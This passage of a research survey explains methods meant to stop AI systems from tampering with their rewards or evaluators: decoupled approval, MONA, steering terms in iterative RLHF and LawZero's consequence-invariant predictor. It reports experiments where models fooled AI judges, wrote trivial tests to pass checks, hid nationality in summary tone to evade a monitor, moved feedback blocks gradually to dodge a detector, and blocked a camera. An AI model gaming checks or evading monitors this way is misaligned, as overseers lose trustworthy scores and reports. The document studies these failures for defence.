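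The persuasive arguments used 41 different techniques but had no more effect than a plain justification. The judges responded to whether the explanation supported the answer in front of them, not just to the extra text. Generic filler made them slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from another question made all 14 much stricter. However, an AI model could also write a supporting explanation for a wrong answer. Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when explanations came with them, though Luna showed the usual weakness on a second set of images.

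So the truth criterion gives the average explanation in this experiment no credit, however sincere it was. That seems right if the score is meant to measure correctness, but explanations also help people understand, and a score for correctness leaves that out.

Checking a few answers against the facts may be enough to stop a system from learning to fool its evaluator. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that learned by having an AI evaluator answer questions about its solutions. The system's accuracy improved at first, then collapsed while its reward kept rising, because it had learned to get the evaluator to say "yes" to wrong solutions. The collapse did not happen when the evaluator saw the correct answer for 10% of the problems, or even 1%.

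The criterion does not cover answers that are neither true nor false, such as advice or a poem. It also does not stop a system from misleading with true statements, a practice called *paltering*. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares a model before and after RLHF. The evaluator gave its top rating to more than 80% of the trained model's answers, 48% more than before, but paltering, empty rhetoric, weasel words and unverified claims all became more common. The criterion does not stop the self-fulfilling bank forecast either. The answer "run" would score 0 if no run happened, so it keeps its full 0.9 and still scores higher than "calm".

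### Reward models that look for the question in the answer

Another approach builds the distinction into the reward model. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) draw a causal graph in which an answer depends on the intent behind the user's prompt and on *artefacts* such as length or flattery, which they assume are independent of the prompt. The reward should depend on the intent.

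Nobody observes the intent, so Lu and colleagues estimate how well an answer reflects it by trying to reconstruct the prompt from the answer. They trained a decoder on 20,000 prompts with four answers each. The answers to a prompt came from different sources, so their styles varied while the intent stayed the same. A larger reconstruction error means the answer is less about the prompt. They then added this error as a signal when training the reward model.

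The decoder told an original answer from a longer or more flattering rewrite 87.7% of the time. It could not tell the answers people preferred from those they rejected, so it measures something other than human preference. With the signal, the larger of two reward models improved from 83.22% to 86.83% on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models pick the better of two answers. This is only slightly better than an earlier method, which reached 85.93% on the same data. The signal had a clearer effect on length bias. When two answers had the same content but different lengths, the ordinary reward model favoured one length about three times in four, while the new one was close to even.

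Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their signal can reward an answer that is on topic but false. The experiment by Cai and colleagues suggests how much this matters, because the explanations that misled judges there were specific to the question. In the bank example, the method would discount a compliment that could accompany any answer, but not a false claim about the bank's cash, because the user asked about the cash. The signal can also penalise good answers. Refusal is often the right response to a harmful request, but it departs from the prompt's intent, and the larger reward model's safety score fell from 89.73% to 88.24%.

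### What the graph leaves open

Designers can settle some cases from the graph alone, by checking how they built the system to see whether an arrow exists. The edited test file reaches the score by a path that bypasses the program, and a reward model that isn't given the passage has no access to the facts. Flattery and text crafted to fool a judge require a judgement as well as the graph, but one that few people would dispute.

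People disagree about whether clear explanations and frightening facts affect a score through content or through tampering. Experiments can help answer this. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes AI models arguing legal cases before AI judges. Some advocates got a summary of the arguments from the original case, and others did not. In all eight pairings of two advocate models with four judges, the advocate with the summary won more often. The legal arguments, and not only the fluency of the writing, therefore seem to have influenced the judges. But the design works because the original case had already supplied arguments that everyone could accept as substance.

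There may be no such agreement about a frightening fact. Suppose an answer warns that a bank is in danger and truthfully reports that a tenth of its deposits left on Friday. The judge passes it with probability 0.90, but would pass it with probability 0.60 if she stayed calm. At one bank, Friday is payday for the town's largest employer, and the money comes back every month. Holding the judge's fear at its default would improve her grading there. At another bank, the money has gone for good, and a judge who felt no alarm would not have understood the fact. Both banks have the same diagram and the same numbers, so choosing whether to cut the path through fear requires a view about how a judge ought to react to lost deposits. Measuring how judges do react cannot provide that view.

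## Training methods that cut the path: decoupled approval and myopic optimisation

A path-specific objective needs an estimate that designers rarely have when the protected variable is a reviewer's trust or the software that records her ratings. Two training methods cut the path without it. *Decoupled approval* changes which action a rating trains, and *myopic optimisation* changes how far back credit for a reward extends.

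### Rating an action the system did not take

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, consider a system that can tamper with every channel through which people give it feedback. Suppose a reviewer rates the bank system's conduct each week, taking the likely long-term effects into account. They call this kind of rating *approval*. Because it already covers the long term, each rating only needs to train the action it concerns. The reviewer gives 1 to an honest forecast and would give 0 to editing the ratings file, but editing the file adds 10 to whatever she enters that week. (The three numbers come from a small example in the paper.)

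If she rates the action the system took, an honest forecast earns 1 and editing the file earns 10, so the system learns to edit the file.

Decoupled approval instead draws two actions independently from the system's current policy. The system carries out the first, a. The reviewer rates the second, the *query* k, and the rating trains only k:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\tilde d\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s).$$

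Here θ stands for the network's parameters, α for the step size, s for the current situation and $\tilde d$ for the rating received, after any tampering. The gradient points in the direction that makes k more likely, so a higher rating produces a larger step towards k.

If the system edits the file with probability p, the average rating is 1 + 10p for a query about an honest forecast and 10p for a query about editing the file. The honest forecast's average rating is 1 higher for every value of p.

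The general proof takes one step. Write the rating as δ(s,k) + c, where δ is the reviewer's true approval of the query and c is the distortion caused by the action taken. Since a and k are independent, the expected update is

$$E[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)] + E[c]\;E[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)].$$

The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all the actions add up to 1, so increases in some are cancelled by decreases in others. That leaves the update that honest ratings would have produced.

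In the diagram for ordinary training, one action does both jobs:

- action → ratings file → score
- action → score

Decoupled approval splits that node in two:

- action taken → ratings file → score
- action rated → score

The diagram has no arrow from the action being rated to the file, so nobody has to work out what an untouched file would have contained.

A and k are independent only for a given policy, and the policy changes during training. Suppose the system edits the file with probability 0.9 in the first half of training and 0.1 in the second. The honest forecast is rated 10 and editing 9 in the first half, then 2 and 1 in the second. But nine tenths of the queries about editing fall in the first half, when every rating is inflated. Averaged over all of training, editing therefore gets 8.2 and the honest forecast 2.8. This affects Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each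 action's value. Uesato and colleagues correct for it by giving rarer queries larger updates. They ran a two-action example 100 times from random starting estimates. With the correction, the system preferred the honest action for more than 80% of training in 98 runs. Without the correction it did so in 15 runs, and with training that rates the action taken, in none.

### Apples and blocks

The main experiment took place in a simulated room where an agent collected apples. The room also contained pairs of blocks that the agent could push or throw, and the distance between the two blocks in a pair stored the agent's feedback. An episode counted as tampering if the stored feedback was ever wrong by more than 10.

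| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary, on the stored reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| ordinary, on a reward the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

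The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% rate is probably about how often an agent disturbs them by accident. Most of the improvement over ordinary training came from approval, and decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. The approval came from a network that had already learned the task from the secure reward. The experiment therefore tests what happens when a competent judge sends approval over an insecure channel, but not how to find such a judge. The figures are averages of only two runs. In a second task, where the judge also penalised tampering, agents trained on approval tampered in 1% to 3% of episodes with or without decoupling.

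Uesato and colleagues also tried punishing tampering directly. They trained a detector that caught every tampering episode of an agent it had not seen before, then used its output as a penalty when training a new agent. The new agent learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector.

### Distortions that favour one answer

The proof assumes that tampering shifts the ratings of all queries by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues call this too strong for many real settings, because some actions raise only their own rating. Flattery is an example. Decoupling protects a reviewer from the influence of the published answer, but she still has to read the answer she is rating, so a flattering answer can raise its own rating.

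The self-fulfilling forecast violates the assumption too. Suppose the system publishes one forecast and the designers score a second, drawn independently, against what happens at the bank. If the system publishes "run" with probability p and "calm" otherwise, a run follows with probability 0.3 + 0.6p. The panic raises the score of "run" and lowers the score of "calm". "Run" scores higher whenever p is above one third, so a system that starts above that learns to publish "run" every week.

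This applies Taylor's rule for ignoring a channel as a training method. The default is the system's own current behaviour, which changes as the system learns. That does no harm when the distortion is the same for every answer, but here the starting point determines the result.

In the apple task, the agent trained with decoupled approval scored 13.7, slightly below the 14.8 of the agent with a secure reward. The burden on the reviewer may be a bigger drawback, since she has to judge actions that nobody carried out. Uesato and colleagues also needed around 100 million steps of experience, which is too many for people to rate, though a program could.

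### Credit that stops at the next step

In the apple experiment, the agents that Uesato and colleagues trained on approval without decoupling threw blocks that lay on their way to the apples. They did not go looking for blocks, because no later reward could make up for the detour.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applies this short-sightedness to language models. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The method is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacks*, which are strategies that earn a high score in a way the designers don't want and take at least two steps, none of them enough alone. For example, a system might first weaken a test and then pass it.

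Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the action at step i with its own reward and all the rewards that follow, $\sum_{j \ge i}\gamma^{\,j-i} r_j$, where γ is a discount for later rewards. MONA credits it with

$$r^I_i + r^A_i,$$

the immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, which is her forecast of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The two diagrams differ at the end:

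- ordinary training: action → next state → later actions → later rewards → credit for the action
- MONA: action → next state → overseer's approval → credit for the action

MONA removes the arrow from later rewards to the credit for the earlier action. By the path test, there can be no instrumental control incentive (ICI) on any later state or reward, but there can still be one on the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the system could still gain by making a human rater expect good results. The action still affects what comes later, so side effects remain.

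In the two-week version of the bank example, a measured first forecast earned trust that was worth 0.3 in the second week if the system then chose the best forecast. Ordinary training credits the first forecast with that 0.3. Under MONA, the first forecast gets credit for trust only if the reviewer thinks, when she rates it, that the trust is worth having.

### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In the two language-model settings, both methods received the same ratings at each step and differed only in how far back they assigned credit.

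In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then a program, which it had to run against those tests. The prompt told the model to be a bad programmer, because otherwise it solved these problems too well to learn anything. Another model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was cheating. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and a program that returned its input unchanged, while the MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Across ten training runs per method, the ordinary agent got a higher measured reward but scored lower on separate, better tests.

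In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the applicant's cash flow predicted the right decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. With a score of 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA reached about that level. Ordinary training exceeded it, although its summaries almost never triggered the monitor. The ordinarily trained model had learned to describe the same finances more doubtfully for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and to use that difference in tone when deciding. Switching the nationality on otherwise identical applications made its performance collapse but did not change the MONA agent's.

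The monitor did not cause the model to conceal nationality. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary agent still hid the information in its tone. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

The third setting was a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into the hole, and the episode ended when the camera saw a box go in. The designers wanted only one box in the hole, but an agent that first blocked the camera with a box could push in both and earn 2, less 0.01 for each step. The MONA agent pushed in one box, while agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training from a policy that always cheated, and the agent unlearned the cheat,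 so the method can remove this behaviour as well as keep an agent from discovering it.

### What the overseer has to forecast

In the grid, the approval came from the values of a policy that already did the task as intended, sometimes with random noise added. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval instead equals the future reward that the best possible policy would collect, MONA finds a policy that is optimal for the measured reward. They offer this as a proof that MONA can perform well, but in the grid, the best policy for the measured reward blocks the camera. An overseer who forecast the score perfectly would approve of moving the box in front of the camera, and MONA would learn to do it. The protection comes from an overseer who approves actions she expects to lead to what she wants, rather than to a high score. The short horizon only ensures that her forecast shapes what MONA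 learns.

Approval can also bring back the path that MONA cut. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues tried an approval method that looked objective: a frozen copy of the model made a decision from each summary, and the result of that decision set the summary's approval. The agent soon learned to put nationality into the tone of its summaries again, since the frozen model responded to it. The path now ran from summary to frozen model to outcome to approval. A prediction market might fail in the same way, because traders who noticed the tone would correctly bet on a high score.

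The default under MONA is therefore whatever future the overseer has in mind, which may be one where she finishes the task herself or one where the system carries on as she expects. In the bank example, if she rates "run" by how likely it is to come true once depositors read it, she arrives at 0.9, and MONA learns the self-fulfilling forecast. If she asks how likely a run would be with nothing published, she arrives at 0.4. If the designers use the week's actual outcome as the immediate reward, the whole path from forecast to panic to score lies within one step, so MONA does not cut it.

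### Tampering within a step

Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA doesn't help against cheating that takes a single step. In the programming task, the agent could still write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. Telling users what they want to hear is also a single step, as is writing any text that manipulates the person rating it.

Designers can shrink the steps until an overseer can judge each one, but a step is only safe if the system cannot do something unacceptable within it. Nobody knows how short a step would have to be to ensure this for a much more capable system. Designers can also lengthen the horizon to several steps to improve performance, but the trade-off is not smooth. In one small decision problem in the paper, a one-step learner collects 91 and a two-step learner collects −91.

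MONA also doesn't guarantee that a system won't cheat over several steps. The system may learn the first half of a cheat because that half looks good, or it may have learned to cheat in earlier training. Richard Ngo objected in 2020 that a network trained myopically might learn by itself to optimise over longer periods.

There is little independent evidence. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) repeated the grid experiment with an approver that had to learn from examples, and the agent never blocked the camera. But the approver was a very simple classifier, and training lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original. The paper warns that the classifier may have been too weak to teach the agent anything, including how to cheat. It did not test the programming and loan settings, which are closer to real use.

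A system trained with MONA won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't recognise. The usual example of such a strategy is move 37 in the second game between the program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought this drawback too serious for the systems of the time and advised better monitoring instead, except where a developer cannot tolerate even rare disguised failures and does not trust the monitor to find them.

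### When answers train the next reward model

MONA leaves the source of approval exposed, and for language models that source is often a reward model. Developers commonly retrain it on fresh answers from the system it grades, which creates another path:

answers → training data → next reward model → later scores

Standard training treats the current reward model as fixed while it improves the system. The current reward model is therefore the default, and no answer is rewarded for changing the next one, although the answers still change it.

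Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, work out what standard training leaves out. Let θ be the parameters of the answering system, φ*(θ) those of the reward model after it has trained on that system's answers, and J the system's objective. The full effect of a change in θ is

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta} + \frac{\partial J}{\partial\phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}.$$

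The first term is the ordinary policy gradient. The second is the *parameter-steering* term, which standard training drops. They show that including it amounts to training on a modified reward:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) + \langle \bar g,\, I(x,y)\rangle.$$

I(x,y) is the *influence* of answer y to prompt x, meaning how the reward model's parameters would shift if that answer counted slightly more in its training data. The vector $\bar g$ is the direction of shift that would raise the average rating of the system's answers. An answer therefore gets a bonus if retraining on it would make the reward model rate the system's answers higher on average.

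That looks like a reward for corrupting the evaluator, yet Gauthier and colleagues find that it protects against bad answers. The reason is easiest to see in their simplified version, which counts only how training on an answer changes that answer's own rating. When the reward model learns to match a true rating U, the bonus is proportional to −(r − U). An overrated answer loses, because people's ratings will pull its score down, and an underrated one gains. Suppose the weight is such that the bonus equals the whole gap:

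| Answer | Reward model's rating | People's rating | Bonus | Modified reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| confident and wrong | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| plain and correct | 0.7 | 0.8 | +0.1 | 0.8 |

Standard training favours the wrong answer, which can lead to what Gauthier and colleagues call *alignment collapse*, in which the system exploits the reward model's blind spots and retraining on the resulting answers reinforces the errors. In a small simulation, standard training approached the ideal answer and then drifted away, while training with the steering term reached it. Collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted, and a larger reward model substantially improved standard training too.

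They also tested a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, over 500 rounds. In each round the model wrote eight answers and learned from the one with the highest score. A frozen language model, used in place of people, supplied the preferences that trained the reward model. A different model then compared the trained systems on 817 questions designed to elicit false answers.

| Comparison | First preferred | Second preferred | Ties |
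|---|---|---|---|
| steering term computed from the stand-in's preferences, against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 |
| steering term estimated from changes in the reward model, against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 |

Unlike standard training, the first version uses the stand-in when choosing among the eight answers, and some of its advantage may come from this extra information about the true preferences. The second version is the fairer test because it uses only the difference between the reward model's last two states, and its lead is small. Gauthier and colleagues report no loss of quality from either version. They do report that the exact term is intractable for large models, and that the approximations need extra gradient calculations and a weight that needs tuning (10 for the first version, 350 for the second).

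Unlike MONA, which withholds credit for later scores, this method adds credit for the effect on the next reward model. By the path test, that allows an ICI on the reward model which standard training did not have. The method is safe only as far as the ratings behind the reward model are sound. If the confident wrong answer in the table also persuades its raters, who give it 0.95 instead of 0.4, its bonus changes from −0.5 to +0.05. It then scores 0.95 against 0.8 for the correct answer, so the steering term no longer corrects the mistake that standard training makes.

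## Consequence-invariant training: a condition on the training process

Selection can reward a forecaster for its effects on the world even if no single update does. Suppose designers train ten bank forecasters only on old records, publish each one's forecasts at different banks for a year, and keep the one that was right most often. A forecaster that always outputs "run" is right in 90% of weeks, and one that always outputs "calm" is right in 70%, so the designers will probably keep one that causes panics. Decoupled approval and MONA don't cover this step, because both concern how ratings are used to train actions.

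Bengio and colleagues apply their condition to the whole process that produces a predictor, including the choice between finished candidates. In *consequence-invariant training*, no update or selection depends on the effects of deploying the model's outputs. The condition is part of Scientist AI, a design that LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal, is developing.

### A predictor trained on a fixed record

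The design centres on a predictor Q, which takes a statement y and a context x and returns Q(y | x), its probability that the statement is true. Before training, a step called *contextualisation* rewrites the data so that "the Earth is flat" becomes "this society's website claimed in 2025 that the Earth is flat". Only measurements, program outputs and proofs stay as plain facts. The predictor has to estimate for itself whether each claim is true, because that helps to explain who made it. The aim is to learn from human writing without imitating the writers' goals.

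The training target is a Bayesian posterior $P_n$, obtained by updating a *prior* $P_0$ on a fixed dataset $D_n$. The prior is a probability distribution over possible causal models of the world that favours models with short descriptions. The training objective $J$ measures how far $Q$ is from $P_n$ and is zero only when the two are equal.

Requirement 3.36 of the paper then forbids any signal that rewards, penalises, ranks or selects a predictor because of the consequences of deploying its answers, whether those consequences are realised, predicted or merely desired. It applies to the objective, to the update rule and to the choice between *checkpoints*, the copies of a model that developers save during training. For the bank forecaster, it sorts common practices like this:

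| Practice | Does the requirement allow it? |
|---|---|
| score answers about past weeks against the archive | yes |
| train the system to estimate what would follow if someone published "run" | yes |
| reward forecasts that came true after publication | no |
| penalise forecasts that started a run | no |
| keep the checkpoint that proved most accurate once in use | no |
| withhold a forecast because it would probably start a run | yes, if separate software does it after training |

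The requirement rules out good preferences as well as bad ones. An impact measure that penalised the predictor for frightening depositors would violate the requirement, as would a reward for frightening them, because either would give the predictor a preference about what depositors do.

In the diagram, the deployed answer affects readers and, through them, the world, while the score comes from a dataset that already existed. As with the counterfactual oracle, no path runs from a reader to the score, but here nobody has to hide any answers.

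### Forecasting effects without earning credit for them

A useful predictor must still know that forecasts cause runs. Bengio and colleagues therefore represent the deployed answer $\tilde Q$ as a variable of its own, separate from the predictor's estimate, and train the predictor on questions about interventions on it. With R for a run in the coming week, the right answers for the bank are

$$Q(R \mid do(\tilde Q=\text{run}))=0.9,\quad Q(R \mid do(\tilde Q=\text{calm}))=0.3,\quad Q(R \mid do(\tilde Q=\text{silence}))=0.4.$$

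Training penalises each number only for its distance from the posterior. In this model, publishing an answer can change only the future, not the dataset, so it cannot improve the answer's score by changing the evidence.

One way to build this is to split the objective in two. The first part fits beliefs about the past and about causal mechanisms to the data. The second part fits forecasts of consequences to those beliefs, with a *stop-gradient* that prevents its errors from adjusting anything in the first. This keeps the predictor from learning a theory of depositors just because it makes them easier to forecast. Bengio and colleagues say they have not analysed whether this construction satisfies their formal condition.

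Separate software, called the *scaffold*, decides what to publish, including which forecast to use when several would come true. An earlier overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), *The Scientist AI*, suggested choosing without regard to consequences, for example by picking the forecast that commits least about the future. If forecasts of 80% and 30% would both come true, that rule would presumably pick 30%, which is closer to even odds. The later paper allows the scaffold to prefer the forecast with the lower risk of harm. Fornasiere and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to ensure accurate answers to these "what if you published q" questions. The bank archive, for instance, may contain no week when anybody published "run".

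### The condition as a symmetry

Requirement 3.36 depends on the word "because", which is hard to check in a training program. Section 5.1 of the paper gives a mathematical counterpart, based on the idea that a process that does not favor particular futures should treat equally likely ones alike.

Let σ be a reversible relabelling of possible worlds that changes nothing in the past and gives every event the same prior probability as before. For example, σ might turn every future coin toss into its opposite. Applied to a predictor, it gives a new predictor that answers each question as the old one answered the relabelled question:

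$$(\sigma Q)(y \mid x) = Q(\sigma y \mid \sigma x).$$

The definition has three parts, each of which must hold for every such σ:

- A predictor is consequence-invariant if σQ = Q.
- An objective is consequence-invariant if J(σQ) = J(Q).
- A training process ν is consequence-invariant if an update from any predictor Q to another predictor Q′ is exactly as probable as an update from σQ to σQ′.

Requirement 5.4 asks this of the objective and the process, but not of every predictor along the way. A half-trained network makes lopsided errors and would almost certainly fail. The target itself passes. Relabelling changes neither the dataset nor any prior probability, so

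$$P_n(\sigma y \mid \sigma x)=\frac{P_0(\sigma y,\sigma x, D_n)}{P_0(\sigma x,D_n)}=\frac{P_0(y,x,D_n)}{P_0(x,D_n)}=P_n(y \mid x).$$

By Claim 5.5, which connects the two requirements, an objective that rewards preferred futures is not invariant. Suppose an objective favours predictor $Q_1$ over an equally accurate $Q_2$ only because deploying $Q_1$ makes event $E_1$ likely, while deploying $Q_2$ makes $E_2$ likely, and the two events have equal prior probability. Let σ swap the events. The objective should then favour $\sigma Q_2$ over $\sigma Q_1$. But an invariant objective gives $\sigma Q_1$ the same score as $Q_1$ and $\sigma Q_2$ the same score as $Q_2$, so it would also have to favour $\sigma Q_1$ over $\sigma Q_2$, which is a contradiction.

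Bengio and colleagues describe this as a claim supported by an argument rather than a theorem, and say it covers a standard class of violations. They leave open exactly how the two requirements are related. They also concede that the formal requirement is hard to test by looking at a predictor's answers, and hope designers can build an objective that satisfies it by construction.

### Steering by true forecasts

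The paper illustrates the symmetry with a number z that starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each step. The system publishes its probability that the next move is up, and if the published figure lies between 1/4 and 3/4, it becomes the actual probability. (The printed formula has its inequality reversed, but the text makes the intention clear.) Any forecast in that range is therefore correct, so checking a system's accuracy can't reveal that it is steering z.

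Suppose a system publishes a forecast of 3/4 whenever z is below 3, 1/4 whenever z is above 3, and 1/2 when z is 3. Starting from 0, z rises by half a unit per step on average and takes an average of six steps to reach 3. After that, it spends seven ninths of its time within one unit of 3. The system keeps z near a chosen value while all its forecasts are perfectly calibrated.

Now take the relabelling that reflects this world left to right. It reverses the chance draws, and it replaces a forecast q published at z with 1 − q published at −z. Reflection preserves the prior if every published forecast was equally likely beforehand, as the example assumes. An invariant predictor must then satisfy

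$$Q(\text{up} \mid z) = 1 - Q(\text{up} \mid -z).$$

The equation requires a system that publishes 3/4 at z = 1 to publish 1/4 at z = −1, but the steering system publishes 3/4 at both points. The equation also requires 1/2 at z = 0, which the steering system does not publish. No invariant predictor can move z towards 3 from both sides.

The protection has gaps. A system that pulls z towards 0 passes, because 0 is its own mirror image, as Bengio and colleagues point out. A system that pulls positive numbers towards 3 and negative ones towards −3 also passes. It steers just as strongly, and only the choice of side is left to chance.

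The bank example shows a bigger gap. After silence, a run has probability 0.4 and no run has 0.6, so no permitted relabelling swaps them. Relabellings can still shuffle the ten draws, but they turn "there will be a run" into an event such as "the draw will be 1, 2, 3 or 5". Nobody would ask about that event, and the condition applies only when the predictor can receive the relabelled question. It therefore does very little to constrain a predictor that favours runs. Bengio and colleagues call the dependence on available symmetries a critical caveat but do not analyse it. For ordinary questions whose answers are not equally likely, the protection has to come from the informal requirement.

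### Guarding the answers

The scaffold also checks each answer for harm. Designers name a harmful event H, and the predictor estimates its probability p if the system publishes the answer and if it abstains. The scaffold withholds the answer if publishing would raise the *log-odds* of H, ln(p/(1−p)), by a threshold α or more compared with abstaining.

Suppose the harmful event is a bank run and α is 1. Publishing "run" raises the log-odds of a run from −0.41 to 2.20 at the original bank, an increase of 2.6, and by 2.0 at the weaker bank. The scaffold withholds "run" at both banks but can publish "calm", which lowers the log-odds. The check therefore prevents the side effect at the weaker bank that a path-specific objective allowed, but only because the designers have declared that runs are harmful. It works like an impact measure that counts changes in one direction and is applied outside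 training.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor might put the chance at 55%. If it also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, the user gets no prediction.

### The safety bound

The check uses the predictor's own estimates, so a predictor that underestimates harm could let its harmful answers through. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor *dangerous* if its guarded answers, taken together, would raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit compared with always abstaining. The posterior $P_n$ is the judge of this. Theorem 5.26 bounds the chance that training has produced a dangerous predictor at any step t:

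$$\nu_t(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \cdot R_{\text{shell}}.$$

Both factors are defined by sorting all predictors into narrow bands by training loss. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the networks are random. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous predictors within a band. If at most 5 in a billion random networks are dangerous in any band, and training multiplies that share by at most 100, then the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most 5 in 10 million.

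The proof is short. After training, the share of dangerous predictors in each band is at most $C_{\text{bad}}$ times its starting value, which is at most $R_{\text{shell}}$. The overall chance is an average of these shares over the bands, so it cannot exceed the largest share.

The theorem doesn't show that either factor is small. If training in the example found a dangerous predictor every time, $C_{\text{bad}}$ would be at least 200 million, and the theorem would correctly report that the chance is at most 1. The parts of the argument have quite different standing:

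| Part of the argument | Standing |
|---|---|
| the exact posterior satisfies the symmetry | proved |
| the bound holds if $C_{\text{bad}}$ exists | proved |
| an objective that rewards preferred futures breaks the symmetry | argued informally |
| dangerous predictors are rare at every loss level | argued informally |
| training does not concentrate on them | assumed, with consequence-invariance as the reason |
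| guarded answers from the exact posterior are safe | assumed |
| contextualisation separates facts from claims well enough | required, with no algorithm given |

Consequence-invariance is a reason to believe that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small, though the proof doesn't use it. Training contains no signal that points towards harm, but dangerous predictors could still share some feature that training favours for other reasons. The posterior is also both what predictors are trained to match and the standard for judging whether they are safe. If the data contain no case of a forecast starting a run, the posterior may put the chance of a run at 0.4 whatever the system publishes. A predictor that agrees with it then counts as safe, even if its forecast frightens depositors.

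The case for a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. In the paper's example, a check on a mental-health chatbot has to misjudge 100 turns of conversation for each of 100 users. If each mistake had probability 0.01 and they were independent, all 10,000 would occur together with probability $10^{-20000}$. The paper gives this figure only for scale, and the theorem doesn't need independence. But the figure is so small almost entirely because of independence. If one faulty belief, such as that warm replies are never harmful, caused all 10,000 mistakes, and one network in a hundred held it, the share of networks making all of them would be 0.01. According to an appendix, this rarity can disappear if harmful errors line up with directions in which a network can vary with little increase in loss.

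A commenter on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a forum post announcing the team's 2025 proposal, had already imagined sampling networks at random until one reached a low loss, and assumed nobody would think this safer than ordinary training. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is a worst case over exactly these samples, so the bound relies on the opposite intuition. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing that intuition by training many networks from different random starts and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. The test could refute the claim by finding many such networks, but it could not establish the claim.

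### Data shaped by earlier models

The dataset is fixed during training, but earlier predictors may have helped to make it. Suppose a previous forecaster published a prediction of a bank run every week, which caused runs in 90% of the weeks in the archive. If the archive also includes the forecasts, the new predictor can learn that runs follow them. If not, it may learn only that banks like this one have runs in 90% of weeks, and answer 0.9 when asked for the probability of a run if no forecast is published. This is how retraining settles on a stable forecast, and consequence-invariance doesn't prevent it. Preventing it requires data that record what earlier systems published.

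Bengio and colleagues allow the observed effects of deployment into the dataset of a later run, as ordinary evidence. This cannot reinforce the earlier predictor, because its training is over. But the guarantee covers only one run at a time, and as runs become more frequent, the sequence starts to resemble the feedback loop that the requirement forbids within a run. Someone could also plant data so that the posterior itself leads to harm. Contextualisation helps a little by recording a planted claim as something that somebody wrote, but the paper treats deliberate selection of data as out of scope.

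### Developers who choose by results

The requirement forbids choosing a checkpoint based on the errors it makes after deployment. It doesn't address funding one design over another, or customers switching to a rival whose forecasts come true more often. Developers can hardly avoid choosing by results, and nobody would want them to keep a predictor that had proved disastrous.

The bound limits how much such choices can increase the danger. If developers use any rule to pick one of ten finished predictors, the chance that the winner is dangerous is at most ten times the chance for each candidate, because the rule can pick a dangerous predictor only if at least one of the ten is dangerous. In the example, 5 in 10 million becomes 5 in a million. If the next ten candidates are variants of the winner, the factor can apply again, and three rounds could multiply the original chance by up to 1,000.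 One choice leaves a strong guarantee mostly intact, but an industry that repeatedly develops new predictors from its most successful ones could lose it.

### Goals learned by accident

A network might acquire a goal that nothing in its training rewarded. Bengio and colleagues reply that the endpoint of training has no goals, because $P_n$ has no preferences about its own effects, and that a randomly initialised network is too incoherent to have any. The danger lies between these two points, where they say a hidden goal would either show up in the system's explanations of its predictions or require a sustained pattern of wrong answers about harm, which the objective penalises. They accept that a network may hold beliefs it cannot put into words, so its explanations need not reveal everything.

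They also say that the predictor should not start from an existing language model, which may already have absorbed human drives. Experiments on trained models are needed to test whether networks acquire unintended goals in practice, and there are none yet for this design. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

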